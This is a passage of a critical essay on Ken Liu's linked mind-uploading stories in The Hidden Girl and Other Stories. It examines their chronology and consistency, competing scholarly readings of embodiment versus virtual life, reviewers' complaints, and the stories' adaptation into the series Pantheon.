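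The dates below come from Liu's bibliography. The order of events is partly a guess, because the trilogy and "Staying Behind" may overlap. The last column gives each story's position among the nineteen pieces that follow the preface.

| Story | First published | Order of events | Position in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" | March 2014 | 1 | 6th |
| "The Gods Will Not Be Slain" | September 2014 | 2 | 9th |
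| "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain" | May 2015 | 3 | 11th |
| "Staying Behind" | October 2011 | 4 | 7th |
| "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer" | May/June 2011 | 5 | 10th |
| "Seven Birthdays" | November 2016 | starts early, ends last | 17th |

Liu therefore wrote about the far future first and went back to Maddie's childhood three years later. In the book he alternates the three parts of the trilogy with the two 2011 stories, so the reader goes from Maddie to Lowell, back to Maddie, then to Renée, and back to Maddie.

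### Maddie's story with the outcome already known

Cahill (2020), in *Memory and Humanity in The Hidden Girl and Other Stories*, notes that Liu tells the linked stories out of order along "a grand, cosmic timeline". The order affects "Staying Behind" most because of what comes just before it.

In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", Maddie is having trouble at school after her father's death, and his laptop is all she has left of him, as the blogger hawleybenjamin1 recounts in *Day 520* (2025). Someone online then starts looking out for her, and it turns out to be her father, whose mind now runs as software. The narrator of "Staying Behind", the next story in the book, would call him an imitation algorithm. Magazine readers in 2011 had little to weigh against that view except the email from the narrator's mother. Readers of the book have just seen an uploaded father take care of his daughter,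 so they will probably trust the narrator less.

Maddie's experience doesn't prove the narrator wrong, since a good enough imitation of her father would take care of her too. But she has less reason for suspicion, because her father turns up and helps her, whereas the email ends by urging the narrator to have his brain scanned.

The second part of the trilogy gives more support to the narrator's fears. The uploaded minds go to war with one another, and Maddie and her father take part in what *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Hidden Girl and Other Stories* calls "the collapse of civilization". Maddie then loses her father a second time, so uploading doesn't end bereavement in these stories, despite Adam Ever's promises about living forever.

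Renée's story comes next, so readers learn that the uploaded will eventually be at peace and that nobody will be left in the flesh before they learn how things turn out for Maddie. In "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain" she has a digital sister, Mist, whom her father created. Ghan says in Strange Horizons that Maddie takes Mist's creation as confirmation that the digital copy of her father was conscious. This is weak evidence, because programs can already write other programs and nobody thinks they are conscious. Mist herself may be better evidence. If she is conscious, a mind can be conscious on a machine, which makes it more likely that the copy was too.

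Maddie's own choice is less clear. In *Day 525* (2025), hawleybenjamin1 points out that no scene in the last part takes place outside her house, and thinks her uploading would be the natural ending, although Liu leaves it open. Readers have already seen what happens to humanity, so the only open question is what Maddie wants for herself. She also contrasts oddly with Renée, who has no body but has just flown to New York.

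The same blogger wishes that Liu had introduced Adam Ever much earlier, because Ever goes from apparent villain to would-be saviour within about ten pages. That is a fair criticism of the trilogy on its own, but readers of the book met him four pieces earlier, in "Staying Behind".

"Seven Birthdays" comes third from the end. The birthdays are the narrator's seventh, her forty-ninth and so on, each seven times the one before, up to her 823,543rd. Liu thought it was the best story he wrote in 2016. According to Ghan, while the narrator still has a body, she tries to save her estranged mother from dementia.

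Dementia makes the question of identity harder than it is in "Staying Behind", where the dying mother still knows what she wants on good days. If memory and character make someone the same person, the disease is already taking the mother away, and a scan might preserve more of her than her body would. But the longer her daughter waits for a clear yes or no, the less there is to scan. The two reunite after an enormous stretch of time, and the story is the only one of the six that ends with a parent and child back together for good. Liu places it after Sophia's departure and both of Maddie's losses.

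### Whether the six stories fit together

Three characters could claim to have started the uploading of human minds. In "Staying Behind", Adam Ever is the first person to upload, and his company builds the data center in Svalbard. But Maddie's father is already an upload in the first part of the trilogy, long before Ever appears in it. Ghan describes the narrator of "Seven Birthdays" as the woman who "first created the data centers and kickstarted digital humanity".

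All three can fit together, with some effort. Ever may have been the first to upload publicly and by choice, and the woman may have designed machines that his company then sold. The narrator of "Staying Behind" was a baby at the time, so he would know only the version everyone repeats.

Another difficulty is that the uploaded in "Staying Behind" need decades to work out how to have children, yet Maddie's father has already made Mist. Perhaps he succeeded once, and it took others decades to learn how to repeat it.

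The war is the hardest event to fit into a shared timeline. Jason Sheehan's review, MPR News' *'The Hidden Girl' is smart, but not entirely human* (2020), describes a trilogy that ends with "an AI war, a scorched earth". Yet eight years after Year Zero, the family in "Staying Behind" drives through the Southwest, buying pottery and looking forward to a hotel pool. They would surely have mentioned the war if it had already happened. If it happened after this trip, Maddie would have grown up with uploading in the news, and her father's return would hardly be a mystery.

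The reason may be that Liu wrote the trilogy for the Apocalypse Triptych, three anthologies edited by John Joseph Adams and Hugh Howey. Its parts first appeared in those books, *The End Is Nigh*, *The End Is Now* and *The End Has Come*. Liu needed stories set before, during and after a catastrophe. In 2011, by contrast, he had imagined a world that emptied gradually, with wars as a consequence.

A war before Year Zero would at least help explain the population figures. If the war had already killed most of humanity, "most people" could have uploaded and there would still be only the few hundred million Ancients that Renée counts. But such a war would make the pottery shops and the pool even harder to explain.

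Or perhaps billions uploaded and most of them have since died or asked for erasure. But a fall from four billion to four hundred million would mean the Data Center had lost nine in ten of its Ancients. Renée never mentions such a loss, though it would be the worst disaster in the Data Center's history.

The characters' values fit together better than the dates do. Ghan reports that in "Seven Birthdays" early generations of the uploaded consider "the regifting of the earth back to Nature" to be humanity's greatest achievement. The mother's email in "Staying Behind" already hints at this view, and Renée is horrified to learn how much land people once farmed. If the uploaded feel a duty to leave the planet alone, that might also explain why they ration energy so strictly that Sophia needs permission for one small probe.

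So Liu's "single universe" is true in a loose sense. Adam Ever's return in 2015 shows that Liu meant to connect the trilogy to the earlier stories, but he doesn't seem to have checked that they all agree. The link to "Seven Birthdays" is easy to miss, and MPR News' reviewer lists that story among the stand-alone tales.

### Whether Liu prefers the body

Two scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about whether Liu favors physical or virtual life. Ghan reads the collection as a long argument between people who prize having a physical body and people who would rather live as software. He concludes that "neither embodiment nor virtuality can take priority over one another".

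His best evidence is the end of "Seven Birthdays". The narrator's mind has spread through a "matryoshka brain", a term that usually means layers of computers nested around a star to use all its energy. She generates whole universes and no longer expects everyone to agree on one future for humanity. Minds that take the form of star-like spheres share space with people "who still look like people".

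Ghan sharply criticizes the narrator of "Staying Behind" for viewing the uploaded like the *homo sacer* of Roman law, an outcast whom anyone could kill without committing murder. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben revived the term for people whom a society counts as alive but not as members. Ghan thinks the narrator goes further than such a society because he won't even admit that the uploaded are alive.

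Ghan also observes that the narrator keeps changing his test of humanity, starting with free will and moving on to having children. Laura's voice then replies that the uploaded have children now. Both sides agree that children matter, and Liu keeps that idea in the later stories, though he gives Renée eight parents.

A draw depends on having room for everyone. By the end of "Seven Birthdays", each person can have a universe, so nobody's way of life threatens anyone else's. But Lowell has so few children that each one who leaves makes it harder for the rest to stay, and peace between bodies and machines in the very distant future doesn't help the town.

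Dou (2023), in *The Desire for Immortality*, thinks Liu favors life in a body. The article is mainly about another Liu story, "The Waves", whose heroine replaces her flesh with metal and later becomes a pattern of light. Dou argues that people without bodies lose their taste for the world, and that the remedy is "returning to the body". Sophia's plan to live in a robot that will wear out might have supported this reading, if a metal body counts, but Dou doesn't discuss it.

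Instead, Dou writes that Liu himself believes that the world people are destined to live in sustains them and requires their real existence, "not the fantasy of a computer simulation". Dou credits this statement to Liu's 2002 story "Carthaginian Rose".

Dou's sentence is suspiciously close to one in Liu's "Staying Behind". The narrator, dismissing his mother's email, says that the world we were meant to live in "anchors us and demands our presence", and contrasts it with "the imagined landscapes of a computed illusion". Dou's sentence makes the same points and draws the same contrast in different words, and it reads as if the narrator's had been translated into another language and back.

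Other parts of the article make a mix-up more likely. Dou closely paraphrases the mother's speech about sin and death without crediting it, and uses it to explain characters in "The Waves". Dou also applies the father's phrase "a performance for the entertainment of tourists" to the heroine of "The Waves", again without credit. The narrator's remark about dying to make place for our children is attributed to "Brad's mother", although Brad is a neighbour whose mother never appears. Still, Liu could have written the sentence in 2002 and reworked it nine years later.

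Even if the sentence is correctly credited to "Carthaginian Rose", that story is also fiction, so the sentence isn't necessarily Liu's opinion. In "Staying Behind", it belongs to a man who later points a gun at his daughter for disagreeing with him.

Liu's preface to the collection is a reason to be cautious about drawing a verdict from the stories. Liu, a former lawyer, writes that a good story "cannot function like a legal brief" and should be more like an empty house, which readers move into with their own baggage. This counts against Dou's reading, and slightly against Ghan's claim that the stories "attempt to settle the argument". But a preface describes what a writer is aiming for, and a writer who means to leave a question open can still favor one side.

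The best evidence for Dou's view is Liu's 2020 interview with Harvard Magazine. There he praises Thoreau, Emerson and Annie Dillard for their "deep appreciation for the physicality of human existence" and for treating people as part of nature. He worries that modern life threatens the "embeddedness of our identity", and says that cars and the internet come between our bodies and the places and people around us.

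But being embedded in a place and a community isn't the same as being made of flesh. The vandals in the ruins of Boston have bodies and not much else, while Renée has eight parents and a close friend. Liu regards even the uploaded as material beings, and he also told Borealism that "even uploaded, we will not be 'gods'". He seems to care a great deal about physical life without thinking it has to be biological. Of the characters in the two stories, Sophia is probably closest to him.

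### What reviewers disliked

In Publishers Weekly's review *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories* (2019), the anonymous reviewer complained of "sketchy characters" and emotionally flat stories, and said that the female protagonists often descend into cliché. Di Filippo, by contrast, found Liu's protagonists, "quite often women", to be "deeply fleshed out". Neither reviewer uses "Staying Behind" or "Altogether Elsewhere" to support these judgments.

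In "Staying Behind", Carol is a good counterexample to the complaint. She goes along with searching her daughter's room, secretly helps her escape, and then stays with the husband she has deceived. The complaint fits Lucy better, because the plot depends on her decision and a reader still finishes the story without knowing her very well.

A second complaint is that Liu explains too much. His preface contrasts his stories with legal briefs, but Publishers Weekly's reviewer says that the weaker ones do work like briefs, and likens "Byzantine Empathy" and "Real Artists" to infomercials. Sheehan, in MPR News, objects to arguments "clothed in threadbare narrative", but finds the back-and-forth in "Staying Behind" "organic and rounded".

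He is mostly right about that story. The family argue because they have to make a decision, as people do. The paragraph near the start about whether an uploaded man is an artificial intelligence, still human or a mere algorithm reads more like a textbook. Liu hides the explanations better in "Altogether Elsewhere", where Renée has to draw a family tree for school and so describes how people are made.

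The A.V. Club's *Ken Liu's The Hidden Girl reveals one sci-fi puzzle after another* describes "a stunning 250-page collection" inside a 400-page book, and calls one tragedy after another exhausting. None of the six is among the stories the reviewer would cut or finds dull. Even so, a parent and child lose each other in most of the six, and Liu had noticed as early as 2011 that he kept writing about people left behind. He does vary who leaves. Maddie's father dies, Lucy walks out on her parents, and Sophia says goodbye to a daughter who would rather she stayed. These differences are easier to appreciate with a few days between stories.

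Harvard Magazine's reviewer liked the technology but was distracted by the "glorious impossibility" of moving billions of minds into an Arctic server farm. Liu's numbers make it look less impossible. The mother's email mentions hundreds of millions of uploads about twenty years after Year Zero. To reach three hundred million in that time, Everlasting would have had to scan about 41,000 brains a day on average, and a large airport handles several times that many passengers daily.

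Power is the bigger problem. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, so if the machines were as efficient as brains, five hundred million minds would need ten gigawatts, or the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. That is an enormous amount for Svalbard, though not for a planet whose factories have closed. But the computers of 2011 or 2020 would have needed far more power to imitate a brain, if they could do it at all, and Liu doesn't explain how Everlasting made its machines efficient enough.

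### The television series

The animated series *Pantheon*, which Craig Silverstein created for AMC, began streaming in September 2022. Liu names all six stories as its basis without saying what came from each. Maddie is a main character, so the Gods trilogy supplies much of the plot. The influence of "Staying Behind" is probably clearest in the last episode, where an adult Maddie is raising a son in the physical world while many people around her upload. Her situation is roughly the narrator's, although she has far better reason than he did to believe that an upload can be a person, because she knew her father as an upload. "Altogether Elsewhere" is harder to find in the series. The final episode's jump of more than a hundred thousand years is closer to "Seven Birthdays" than to Renée's last day with her mother.
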